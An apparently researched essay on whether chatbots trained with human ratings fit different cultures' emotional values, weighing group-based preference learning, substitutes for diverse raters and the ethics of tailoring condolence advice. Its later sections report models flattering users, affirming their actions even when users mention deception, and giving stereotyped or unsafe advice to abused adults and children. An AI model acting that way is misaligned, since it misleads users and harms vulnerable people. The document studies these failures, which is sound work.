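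For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 28 percent more satisfaction than pooled Nash learning, 12 percent more than serving the four coffees at random, and 8 percent more than the new method. Pooled training raised average satisfaction but served its worst-off group less well than random serving, which requires no training. This is the clearest evidence from human ratings that pooling can hurt subgroups, though the researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average.

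In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated people with different backgrounds rating six explanations of why the sky is blue. Pooled Nash learning left a gap of 36 percent, compared with 7 percent for the new method. Random answers left a gap of 74 percent, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. Pooling is good at removing replies that nearly everyone dislikes, and any replacement has to do that too.

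The method requires developers to name the groups in advance and to know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. Small groups also require a large overall sample, since a group that makes up 1 percent of users contributes only about 100 of every 10,000 comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the method can't beat the limit on pooled methods if the visible context gives no information about what people want. A chatbot that has only a message like Marta's must still guess which reply she would prefer. The method works best when members of a group share a favorite reply, so a setting that records how a user likes to be comforted may be more useful than age or nationality.

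A developer can train a separate model for each group, as Ali and colleagues did for liberals and conservatives, among others, but this becomes impractical when people belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can produce 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any raters. If nobody has recorded raters' groups, a developer can sort raters by their choices instead. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts her choices, retrain the models and repeat. This sorted their simulated raters correctly after four rounds. The method needs several choices from each rater, and real people would be harder to sort because they disagree a good deal within any group.

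Chakraborty and colleagues then train one chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst. In one test, with GPT-4 as judge, the smaller group preferred this chatbot's answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a chatbot trained on pooled preferences in which the group was outnumbered ten to one. The larger group lost nothing, preferring the new chatbot's answers to the original model's 58 percent of the time and the pooled chatbot's 56 percent. In another test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and the method produced reviews that were both. This worked because the two preferences were compatible, but a single reply can't be both mostly cheerful and mostly somber.

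When groups conflict, the rule can deny most people a benefit to protect a few. If 99 percent of mourners gain 1 unit from the upbeat reply and 1 percent lose 5, the rule still favors the somber reply when the developer counts that reply as zero for both groups. Choosing that zero is also a problem, because comparisons reveal only the gaps between replies. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would predict exactly the same choices but could change which group counts as worst off.

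Kim and colleagues propose matching the spread of preferences by giving each reply roughly as often as people rank it first. They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF picked films that people preferred to a random film 78 percent of the time, but it gave some groups' favorites no chance of being picked. The proportional method gave every group's favorite at least 49 percent of its fair share, but people preferred its picks to a random film only 60 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues also prove that with ten options, no method can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its share, because comparisons don't fully show how many people rank each option first.

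*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes training several reward models so that the share of models favoring a reply matches the share of people who do. On four datasets, two to four models together matched people's disagreements better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. This comparison favors the method, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 62–38 split, though a chatbot trained on it may ignore the 38 percent. The method needs several raters for each pair of replies, which rules out much existing data, including most of InstructGPT's. It also requires an extra training run for each reward model and can't identify which real groups the models correspond to.

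A mourner gains little from a chatbot that picks its manner by lottery, even if the lottery is proportional. Halpern and colleagues suggest other ways to use several models, including showing the user more than one reply or letting her pick the model. Either would help Marta more, but she would have to read more or make an extra decision on a bad day.

Matching a whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups, one choosing an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall 50–50 split but is wrong about both groups.

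Developers may not know the spread of preferences in a country where they have no raters. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by having a model write several points of view for each of many demographic groups and predict survey answers from each. Across four open models, the estimates were 8 to 26 percent closer to real national surveys than those of an earlier method. Counting every group equally, which gives small groups more influence, worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by size. However, the surveys covered social and political opinions and health, and accurately predicting how Bangladeshis would answer a pollster doesn't ensure that a model can write a good condolence message in Bengali.

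**Personalization** has the highest ceiling in the table and avoids the question of which groups to recognize. But it depends on knowing a person's taste, and the personal models in PRISM-X gained little from the few ratings they had. A new user has given no ratings. The easiest way to learn what she wants may be to ask, for instance, whether she would like to talk about her father or get help with the arrangements. Her answer reveals the hidden context without any guess about her background. Some people would rather not explain what they need, so the chatbot should still offer some comfort before it asks.

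## Whether models can learn emotional values without diverse raters

If Marta tells a chatbot that she would like a prayer, the chatbot still has to know how her community prays for the dead. Premise 4 is that no other source makes up for what a narrow group of raters leaves out. Yet a pretrained model has probably learned from the writing of far more mourners than any company could hire as raters. Its training text probably includes Filipino families' accounts of the nine nights of prayer after a death, Bangladeshi advice columns, and forum posts in which people complain about friends' clumsy condolences. If the model has learned from this text how people in Manila or Dhaka console each other, a developer may not need raters there. An instruction, or a few cues in the user's message, could be enough for the model to use what it has learned.

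### What models know about other populations

Some evidence from inside the models supports this argument. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, to find the features linked to 26 emotions in English and Chinese. They then tested whether these features could predict people's ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words for pleasantness and arousal. The features shared by the two languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did. Predictors trained on one language also worked in the other, though less accurately.

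These models therefore represent emotion words roughly as English and Chinese speakers understand them. But Marta and Ines want different replies, even though they would probably agree on how unpleasant the word "grief" is. The study also covered only two languages, both with a lot of text online.

A model may also share features across languages because it interprets other languages through English. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) looked for this in models that are now obsolete, in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. They measured how close 271 emotions were to one another inside each model. The English and Japanese patterns had a correlation of 0.06 in separate single-language models, but 0.49 within one multilingual model. The single-language models had learned from different text, so some of the difference between them may not be cultural.

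They also asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the question was in English and began "You live in Japan", GPT-4 answered that it would feel nervous and anxious. When the question was in Japanese, it called the confrontation fun and exciting, an answer the annotators judged inappropriate for Japan.

Researchers have tested models' knowledge of moral values more thoroughly than their knowledge of emotional values. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail and three colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), had GPT models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity, which concerns sanctity and is perhaps the closest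 of the six to religious mourning. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people. The researchers found the same pattern when they questioned the models in local languages and compared them with 4,666 further participants in nine countries, and when they used a different theory of morality. The GPT models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

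Part of the error could come from how people use rating scales. If Nigerians tend to give higher ratings to any statement, a model that ranked their values correctly would still seem to underestimate their moral concern. The study measures overall error by Euclidean distance, which can't distinguish this kind of uniform shift from a mistake about a particular value. A model that is 0.4 points too low on all six values gets a distance of 0.98, about the same as a model that is right on five values and one point off on the sixth.

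A correlation doesn't have this problem, because it stays the same if everyone in a region gives higher ratings. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models' answers to moral questions from the World Values Survey with people's answers. The best models' answers correlated with people's at about 0.90, so they reflect moral opinion around the world fairly well. But the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others, which suggests that differences in how people use the rating scale don't explain the whole gap.

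Neither study shows why the gap exists. Mohammad Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that it probably reflects both the training data and how developers then train models to work as chatbots. New raters would have to add missing information to the model if the training data is responsible, but that information may already be there if the cause is the later training.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

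A chatbot may have learned a population's emotional values without applying them by default. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example using pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange", but when the question mentions Japan, it answers "green".

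They measured this gap in seven models with questions that had an American answer and a local one. They compared how often each model gave the local answer when the question was in English with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey", and when it was in the local language with no country named. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for the smaller of two Gemma models and 22 for the larger. Adding one local word to the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller in every model and language.

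This gives some support to the argument that cues are enough. A Filipino user who mentions the nine nights of prayer may get a more suitable reply than one who writes only that her father has died. But choosing between an American name and a Turkish one is much easier than deciding how to console someone.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which models answered health questions. It used 60 simulated users, ten for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Maori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user followed some of the culture's norms, such as deferring to elders, and avoided others. The user revealed these habits in 18 earlier conversations without ever naming a country. The user then asked a real question from a health forum, and GPT-5.2 checked the reply against a list of ways to accommodate the user's habits. The table shows how often GPT-5.2's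 own replies accommodated them.

| What the model received | Norms the user follows | Norms the user avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| An explicit list of the user's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column hardly changes because a model can suit people who avoid a norm by ignoring that norm. The model did this almost half the time before it knew anything about them. The other column shows how poorly this serves everyone else. Even with a list of the norms a user followed, GPT-5.2 accommodated fewer than a quarter of those norms, so missing knowledge can't be the only problem.

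The low percentages probably exaggerate the failure. The simulated Chinese users followed about eight norms each, and a good answer to one health question wouldn't address all eight. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists. Its scores matched those of two human annotators only 64 and 62 percent of the time, while the annotators matched each other 74 percent of the time. The differences between the rows are better evidence than the percentages, and they show that cues help less than a plain statement.

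### Naming the culture or using its language

The easiest substitute for diverse raters is to tell the model where the user lives. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in six countries how they would feel in 400 situations and had models predict the most common answer in each country. Adding "You live in India" to questions in Hindi raised GPT-4's accuracy by 21 percentage points, while naming Mexico in Spanish questions raised it by only 1.

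Even then, GPT-4 was right about India only 40 percent of the time, and it sometimes ignored the country. It predicted that people in all six countries would be angry if their parents arranged a marriage for them without their input. Anger was the most common answer in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, but in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico most people chose "neutral".

Results for general values are similar. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites a study by Tao and colleagues in which naming a nationality brought later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries. It didn't help for the other 19 to 29 percent. When He and colleagues asked models to write as liberals or conservatives, the models' tweets also still differed emotionally from those of both groups.

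Naming a culture can also produce caricatures. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, stories were more alike and, according to an AI judge, more stereotyped when the prompt named the country. A possible remedy is to change the model's internal activity directly. The researchers subtracted its average activity on prompts without a country from its average activity on prompts with one, then added the difference while the model wrote. This moved the stories towards the local culture without making them more uniform, and it reduced the stereotypes. Somebody still has to decide which culture a user belongs to, and that choice would not distinguish Marta from Ines, who share a culture.

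When users write in their local language, they make that decision themselves, but the results are mixed. GPT-4 predicted Ethiopians' emotions correctly 54 percent of the time in English and 29 percent in Amharic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that models matched Latin Americans better in English than in Spanish.

One explanation is that a model can know more in the local language but understand the question less well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two effects with about 80 models and 13 languages. They estimated each model's ability in each language, once for general questions and once for questions about the local culture. In their formula, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1:

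chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

For Bengali and Greek, average ability was 0.95 lower than in English on general questions but only 0.26 lower on local ones. If a model would get a question right half the time in English, it would get it right in the local language 28 percent of the time if the question was general and 44 percent if it was local. The local language therefore seems to give models better access to local knowledge, but their poorer fluency hides this advantage. The researchers found the advantage in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. If they are right, chatbots should become better suited to people who write in Bengali as the models' Bengali improves, even if no Bangladeshi rates their answers.

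However, the general questions were written in English and translated into other languages, while the local questions were translated into English. Meaning lost in translation would produce the same pattern, and so would a model having seen the original questions in training. The questions were also multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and a model that knows the date of a festival may not know how to speak to a widow.

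Changing the language of a prompt can also alter a model's values without making them more accurate. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments varied with the language of the question, but that the variation didn't preserve real differences between countries. Language is a rough guide to culture, since Chileans and Spaniards both speak Spanish and many Filipinos write to chatbots in English.

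### Simulated populations and survey data

A developer without Bangladeshi raters could try to simulate them. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu et al.) describes a method that needs only public statistics about the population. A model predicts survey answers from several points of view within each demographic group. For each question, it selects relevant characteristics from a list that includes age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. The method combines these into groups and multiplies the published shares to estimate each group's size. If 20 percent of a country's adults are women over 55 and 10 percent are Hindu, it estimates that 2 percent are Hindu women over 55, even if the country's Hindus are mostly young.

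On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with real surveys, the four models tested had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the researchers told them only the country. The improvement is useful, but everything the simulated people say comes from the model. If the model is wrong about what a Bangladeshi widow wants to hear, simulating a hundred such widows will repeat the mistake with slightly different wording.

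Training on real survey answers can give a model information it lacks. In the same tests, fine-tuning Mistral on people's answers to some questions reduced its error on new questions to 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the simulation. But for the other three models, the simulation did better than fine-tuning, so real data doesn't guarantee a better fit.

Czolgowski and Iyasele compared three models, one each from the United States, Poland and China, with World Values Survey answers from 63 groups in those countries, defined by sex, age and education. None of the models fitted its home country best, and the Chinese model's worst match was with China. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst, which took fewer than 1,200 examples and under 15 minutes. The Polish model's overall error fell by 16.8 percent, and its match with all five groups improved. But its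 worst matches, which had been with American groups, were now with elderly Chinese people. A developer with data only from Americans would have seen the improvement but not the poor match with elderly Chinese people.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model about emotions. *ArtECulture* (2026), which tests how well models predict the emotions that images evoke in different cultures, reports that fine-tuning on similar material is currently the most effective way to teach models to do this. The gains carried over to a second test with different images and question formats.

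For condolence, the obstacle is a lack of surveys. The World Values Survey covers subjects such as religion, family and politics. Questionnaires on ideal affect come closer, but they ask people how they want to feel, not how they want others to console them. Someone would have to put that second question to the populations concerned. Respondents would then provide much of the information that this argument expects from raters, though a survey is cheaper to run and could reach older people who would never take online piecework.

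### Written principles and public consultation

With AI feedback, written principles can replace most human raters. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains that Claude uses such principles to produce training data, including rankings of possible replies. The principles include helping people on their own terms and being wary of flattening the world's diversity. This is good guidance for a chatbot that comforts mourners, but it doesn't specify what a mourner in Dhaka would welcome. An AI rater comparing two condolences has to infer that from its earlier training, including any stereotypes it learned. Giving it the mourner's demographic profile may not help, because *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that such profiles didn't reliably move politeness ratings in the right direction.

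Principles work better where they don't depend on cultural knowledge. An AI rater can easily apply a rule such as "find out whether the user is religious before offering a prayer." Such rules can also make up for a narrow pool of raters by requiring them to accept replies they wouldn't want themselves. But such a rule reflects emotional values too, because some people would find the question intrusive on the day their father died.

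Public consultation lets more people influence the principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behavior it wants. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't.

A consultation reveals only what its organizers ask about. PRISM's participants, for example, hardly mentioned religion when asked for general rules for an AI. A developer who wanted to learn about grief would have to show participants several replies to a message like Marta's that differ in ways mourners care about, and the participants would then be doing the same job as raters.

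### Clinicians

Clinicians can tell a developer what tends to help people, which raters may not know. Chalkidis, whose survey ended in September 2025, found no developer that named clinicians among its raters. A month later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had recently helped with its mental health work by writing ideal replies, rating models' replies or giving advice.

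This group of clinicians was much broader than the rater pools of 2022, at least geographically, but it had a different purpose. It focused on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. In these emergencies, emotional needs matter more than emotional values, and a reply that a user dislikes may still be the right one. Most grieving people aren't patients, and a relative or religious leader may know better than a psychiatrist what reply they would find fitting. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent among OpenAI's contractors in 2022, though the two groups were doing different tasks.

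*Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) draws on local clinicians to improve models' replies to people asking for help in Bangla. The researchers collected 625 requests from Facebook posts, a television advice program and student questionnaires, and two Bangladeshi clinical psychologists wrote replies to 188 of them. The researchers put some of these replies into the models' prompts as examples, along with instructions to consider the person's feelings and circumstances before answering. They report that this produced better replies than ordinary prompting.

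| Average score (1 to 5) | Emotional sensitivity | Cultural fit | Clarity | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Every model scored lowest on cultural fit, which was also where the models fell furthest behind the psychologists. Gemini trailed them by 0.7 points on cultural fit and 0.5 on emotional sensitivity. On miscarriage, the category closest to bereavement, Gemini and Claude scored 4.0 for cultural fit and the psychologists scored 4.6. So a handful of local examples helped, but the models still didn't match the people who wrote them.

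Another model, Grok 4, scored the replies, and no one who had asked for help judged them. The psychologists and the models also answered different requests, so differences between the requests may explain some of the gap.

### What the substitutes still need from people

The substitutes differ in how much they need from the population that a developer wants to serve.

| Substitute | New data it needs from that population | Main weakness |
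|---|---|---|
| Naming the culture | None | Stereotypes, and uneven gains |
| Writing in the local language | None | Depends on the model's fluency |
| Simulated members | Public statistics, but no opinions | Repeats the model's mistakes |
| Fine-tuning on surveys | Survey answers | Few surveys cover comfort |
| Principles applied by AI raters | None | The AI rater has to interpret them |
| Public consultation | Participants' views | General questions miss grief |
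| Local clinicians | Their replies, ratings or advice | They know needs better than values |

Premise 4 is too strong if it means that only diverse raters can supply the missing information. Surveys, consultations and clinicians could all supply some of it, and better models may learn more from the text they already have. But in tests so far, the methods that need nothing new from a population leave clear gaps, and the other methods still rely on people from that population, as survey respondents, citizens or psychologists instead of raters. The case for involving people from the population is therefore stronger than the case for involving them specifically as raters.

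Even when a method trains a model without diverse raters, researchers still need them to check the results. The Polish model's new errors came to light only because the researchers had answers from elderly Chinese people, and GPT-4's mistake about arranged marriages came to light only because Belay and colleagues had asked people in six countries.

Developers combine several of these substitutes with human ratings and don't publish how much each one contributes, so it is harder to judge whether today's chatbots already use enough of them. No study has compared any of them with a diverse group of raters on the same condolences. Raters seem to have modest influence when the answers they see are alike, so a well-chosen instruction or a few hundred examples from local psychologists might help a mourner in Dhaka as much as a more representative rater pool would.

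## Whether an AI should fit a group's emotional values

The four premises establish only that a chatbot's emotional choices differ from a population's emotional values. The word "misfit" suggests that this difference is a fault, but it is one only if a chatbot ought to treat people the way their population thinks fitting. That is a moral claim, which surveys and experiments alone cannot settle.

The claim is plausible in ordinary cases. If most people in Marta's town find it glib to bring up the good years on the day someone dies, a chatbot that does so upsets them needlessly. *CCD-Bench* (2025) had models choose among options that different cultures consider legitimate, and the models tended to favor those typical of Nordic and Germanic countries. It concludes that a model helping someone with a family dispute should offer guidance that is "good for their values", not just good in general.

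But family disputes also show a problem with the claim. Suppose that Mina, who is 30, comes from a community that expects children to look after their parents for life. Her father still hits her when she visits, and she asks a chatbot whether to cut him off, which most people she knows would consider shameful. A reply that fits their values might urge her to be patient and forgive him, and she might go back and get hurt again.

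### What raters are for

Who should rate replies to people like Marta and Mina depends on why a developer consults raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public with some right to decide how the system behaves. The table applies these accounts to Marta's message.

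| Raters' role | Who should rate the replies | What to ask them | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who predict the designers' choices well | Which reply would the company prefer? | Some raters have misread the company |
| Evidence about what helps | Clinicians and people who have lost someone | Which reply is more likely to help her? | Some raters are mistaken |
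| Evidence about what a community finds fitting | A representative sample of the community, or people who know it well | Which reply would people here find fitting? | The community is divided, and the data should show how far |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Which reply should the chatbot give? | The developer needs a fair way to decide, such as a majority vote |

If raters only extend the designers' judgment, Coyne is right that worries about their diversity are misplaced. On this account, it made sense for OpenAI to screen InstructGPT's contractors for agreement with its staff, and anyone who disliked the model's condolences should have blamed the researchers' taste rather than the mix of contractors.

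A developer runs into trouble when it mixes the accounts. If it recruits raters from 50 countries to learn what people there find fitting, then drops those who disagree with its staff, it defeats its own purpose. If it also advertises the 50 countries, it may seem to have handed responsibility to the public while keeping most of the control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

It is less clear which account suits condolences, because Coyne gives two answers that bear on them. He assigns style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, mainly to the designers, since a company has an interest in how its product speaks. But he says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community values, which calls for evidence from that community. A condolence raises both questions. The company's claim seems strong for exclamation marks but much weaker for how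 a chatbot addresses a woman whose father has just died, because she, unlike the company, has to live with the result.

The authority account fits some related questions better. A random sample of the public has a reasonable claim to help decide whether chatbots may tell lonely people that they love them, because everyone lives in the resulting society. It's harder to see why the public should decide how a chatbot speaks to Marta about her father. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. For condolences, clinicians could judge whether a reply is likely to help, and local mourners could judge whether its tone is fitting. Even then, if 80 percent of Marta's town would welcome a prayer, that is only a reason to guess that she would too, and it doesn't give the town a right to have her prayed for.

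### When people prefer what doesn't help them

Raters choose the reply they like in the moment, and people often like agreement. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering replies higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. A chatbot trained on such preferences might tell Mina that she owes her father nothing or that he loves her in his own way, depending on which answer she seemed to want.

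Warmth can also appeal to people more at first than it does later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, and Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to participants' psychological and social health. A rater who compares two replies once gives only a first impression, as participants did in the first session.

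Fitting a model to a particular group could make flattery worse, since it trains the model on what that group likes to hear. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fitting four small open models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The researchers rewrote survey questions as chat messages and marked a reply as preferred if it argued for the group's most common answer. After DPO, the models favored their group's most common answer on about 47 percent of new questions, up from 40 percent. The increase was larger for Democrats (from 40 to 53 percent) than for Republicans (from 35 to 42 percent).

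The researchers then tried the models on messages that didn't reveal the user's group. These included 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. The models fitted to Republicans validated the posters less than the original models did in all four cases, while those fitted to Democrats validated them more in three of the four. The models fitted to Democrats were also less likely than the originals to give up a correct answer when a user challenged it. Fitting a group therefore changed the models' sycophancy, but the direction depended on the group and, even within one model, on the kind of sycophancy.

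The training data contained political and social opinions and nothing about comfort, but it changed how warmly the models treated people. One post came from a father who wouldn't let his 14-year-old daughter join an astronomy club. A Llama model fitted to Democrats questioned his decision but called him concerned and involved, while one fitted to Republicans took his side less warmly. Zhao and colleagues point out that such shifts may reflect a moral view the model has absorbed rather than deference to the user. A model fitted to a family-centered group could likewise take Mina's father's side without flattering anyone. But the researchers trained each model only once and didn't compare them with models fitted to random sets of respondents, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the groups.

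Supporters of fitting groups can answer that a narrow pool of raters has the same weakness, because its members like flattery too. The remedy is to ask people later. For example, a developer could ask mourners after a month which reply they were glad to have received, and compare their answers with how they were coping. Fit may also affect whether people accept help, since how they want to feel is linked to how they respond to their physicians. With Mina, the chatbot could adapt its manner to her values while still addressing her needs. It could speak of her father without contempt, ask whether she is in danger, and tell her who can help.

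### When a person rejects the group's norms

Mina's question suggests that she already doubts her community's answer, and she may not be unusual. Borah and colleagues tested how models choose between a local norm and a person's preference, and also gave such choices to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. Participants made 4,098 judgments on 63 situations, saying what they would do and what people would consider appropriate. They agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country. People may see a foreign culture as united because they don't know it well enough to know about its disagreements.

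The models were poor at recognizing which situations divide people. The correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's was 0.24 at best. Models also gave norms more weight in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones, and were least willing to allow a personal preference when the person came from the country where the scene took place. A chatbot with these tendencies would give Mina less freedom to break with custom than a foreign visitor. Many of the situations concerned etiquette, and the models could choose between only two answers, so they may behave differently when someone is getting hurt.

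Mina may need to understand a norm even if she rejects it. If she stays away from her father, she may have to explain herself to aunts who think she has disgraced the family, and a chatbot without information about their expectations can't help her prepare. A chatbot can use a community's values to describe what she will face without assuming that she shares them. This makes knowledge of a group useful to dissenters too, but it weakens the case for letting the group's preferences determine the advice.

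### When tailoring becomes stereotyping

A chatbot that adapts to groups may misjudge what each group values. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas about family, marriage, work and health, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two AI judges scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than answers to the World Values Survey in the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype.

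The comparison with the survey is weak. Japan's score for attitudes to divorce is exactly 5, which taken literally would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the most accepting answer. The scores probably show where countries stand relative to one another. If so, subtracting them from the judges' scores doesn't clearly measure a gap. The dilemma about arranged marriage also relies on the divorce question, though people can accept divorce and still expect parents to choose a spouse.

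A better test of stereotyping is to compare replies to the same message with and without the user's country. When a sentence naming the country was added to a message in the local language, the average score fell from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico, from 3.95 to 3.50 for China and from 3.90 to 3.63 for Japan. It hardly changed for Germany. Each average covers only 30 replies, but the pattern suggests that users from some countries get more family-minded advice just for mentioning where they live. The study didn't measure whether they want it. If Mina named her country, a chatbot might insult her by assuming that leaving is unthinkable for her, or that violence is normal where she comes from.

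The best defense of group tailoring is that a chatbot can't avoid assumptions by treating everyone alike. Its usual manner suits some people better than others, and those it suits may mistake it for neutral. This is a good reason to question the default, but a weak reason to tailor by group, because nationality and ethnicity explain so little of what individuals want. Replacing one poor guess with another that is slightly better on average isn't worth much if people can also see that the chatbot has judged them by their nationality.

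### When the norm silences people

A developer could avoid stereotypes by surveying Mina's community properly and find that most people there do think a daughter shouldn't show anger at her father. A chatbot that fitted this value accurately would treat Mina's anger as disrespect. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "emotional injustice" for persistently misreading some groups' emotions in ways that deny their legitimacy. A chatbot that matched the community's ratings perfectly could do this to Mina.

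A chatbot that misfits a population's emotional values may in some cases serve the user well. The largest average gap that Jeripity Venkata found between AI advice and survey answers, 1.85 points, concerned a newly married woman whose husband and family expect her to give up her career. She says plainly that she doesn't want to. To close the gap, the chatbot would have to press more women in her position to do as their families say.

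The developer's own culture isn't a safe alternative, because it also has norms that silence some emotions. Curry (2022) warned in *Computer says "No"*, an early argument against empathetic chatbots, that soothing users without any real basis promotes a narrow idea of happiness as the absence of "negative" emotions. A chatbot that hurries Marta on to the good years tells her, in effect, that she has been sad for long enough. People who hold back their anger or grief may value that restraint, and an outsider who urges them to express those feelings could also be imposing a norm.

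One way to tell the cases apart is to ask the people a norm restrains separately from those who benefit from it. This follows from Coyne's distinction between a representative pool, which mirrors the population, and a diverse one, which includes people placed to notice different harms. In a representative sample of Mina's community, adult daughters with violent fathers might make up 2 percent of raters, and pooling the ratings would hide their views. If most of these daughters reject the rule against anger, everyone else's approval should count for little. If they defend it, outsiders have reason to hesitate before rejecting it, though people sometimes defend rules that hurt them because they see no way out.

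Some limits should therefore hold whatever a group prefers. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, applied such limits when testing how chatbots answer children aged 7 to 11. They rewarded replies that suit a child's country but called safety "non-negotiable" and rejected "culture-based excuses for unsafe guidance". The limits are needed even without cultural tailoring. Of 65 replies to questions that named no country and in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter sent the child to a parent or relative without qualification. Only 31 percent explicitly recommended an adult who wasn't involved. Mina is an adult and can decide for herself, but "talk it over with your family" would be poor advice for her too.

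### Four policies compared

A developer can respond to these conflicts in several ways. The table gives the main policies in their simplest form.

| Policy | What it protects | What it gives up | What Mina might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared manner for everyone | Equal treatment, and no guesses about identity | Fit for people whom the usual manner doesn't suit | Advice that ignores what leaving would cost her |
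| A default for each group | Customs that users may be too upset to explain | Dissenters, and people the chatbot places in the wrong group | Pressure to forgive her father |
| Individual choice within limits | Control over how the chatbot treats her | Ease, and help for people who don't know what they want | The manner she picked, with warnings she can't turn off |
| Asking first | Accuracy without a profile | Immediate comfort, and privacy for people who dislike questions | A question about her safety and what she hopes for |

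Research on emotional conversations with AI gives some support to individual choice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a study that followed 981 people for 28 days. However, the choice seems to be whether to talk to an AI or a person, not which manner the AI should have. The paper's full title adds that such support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. If using a chatbot changes what people want from it, a setting that a user picks after six months may partly reflect preferences she developed by using it.

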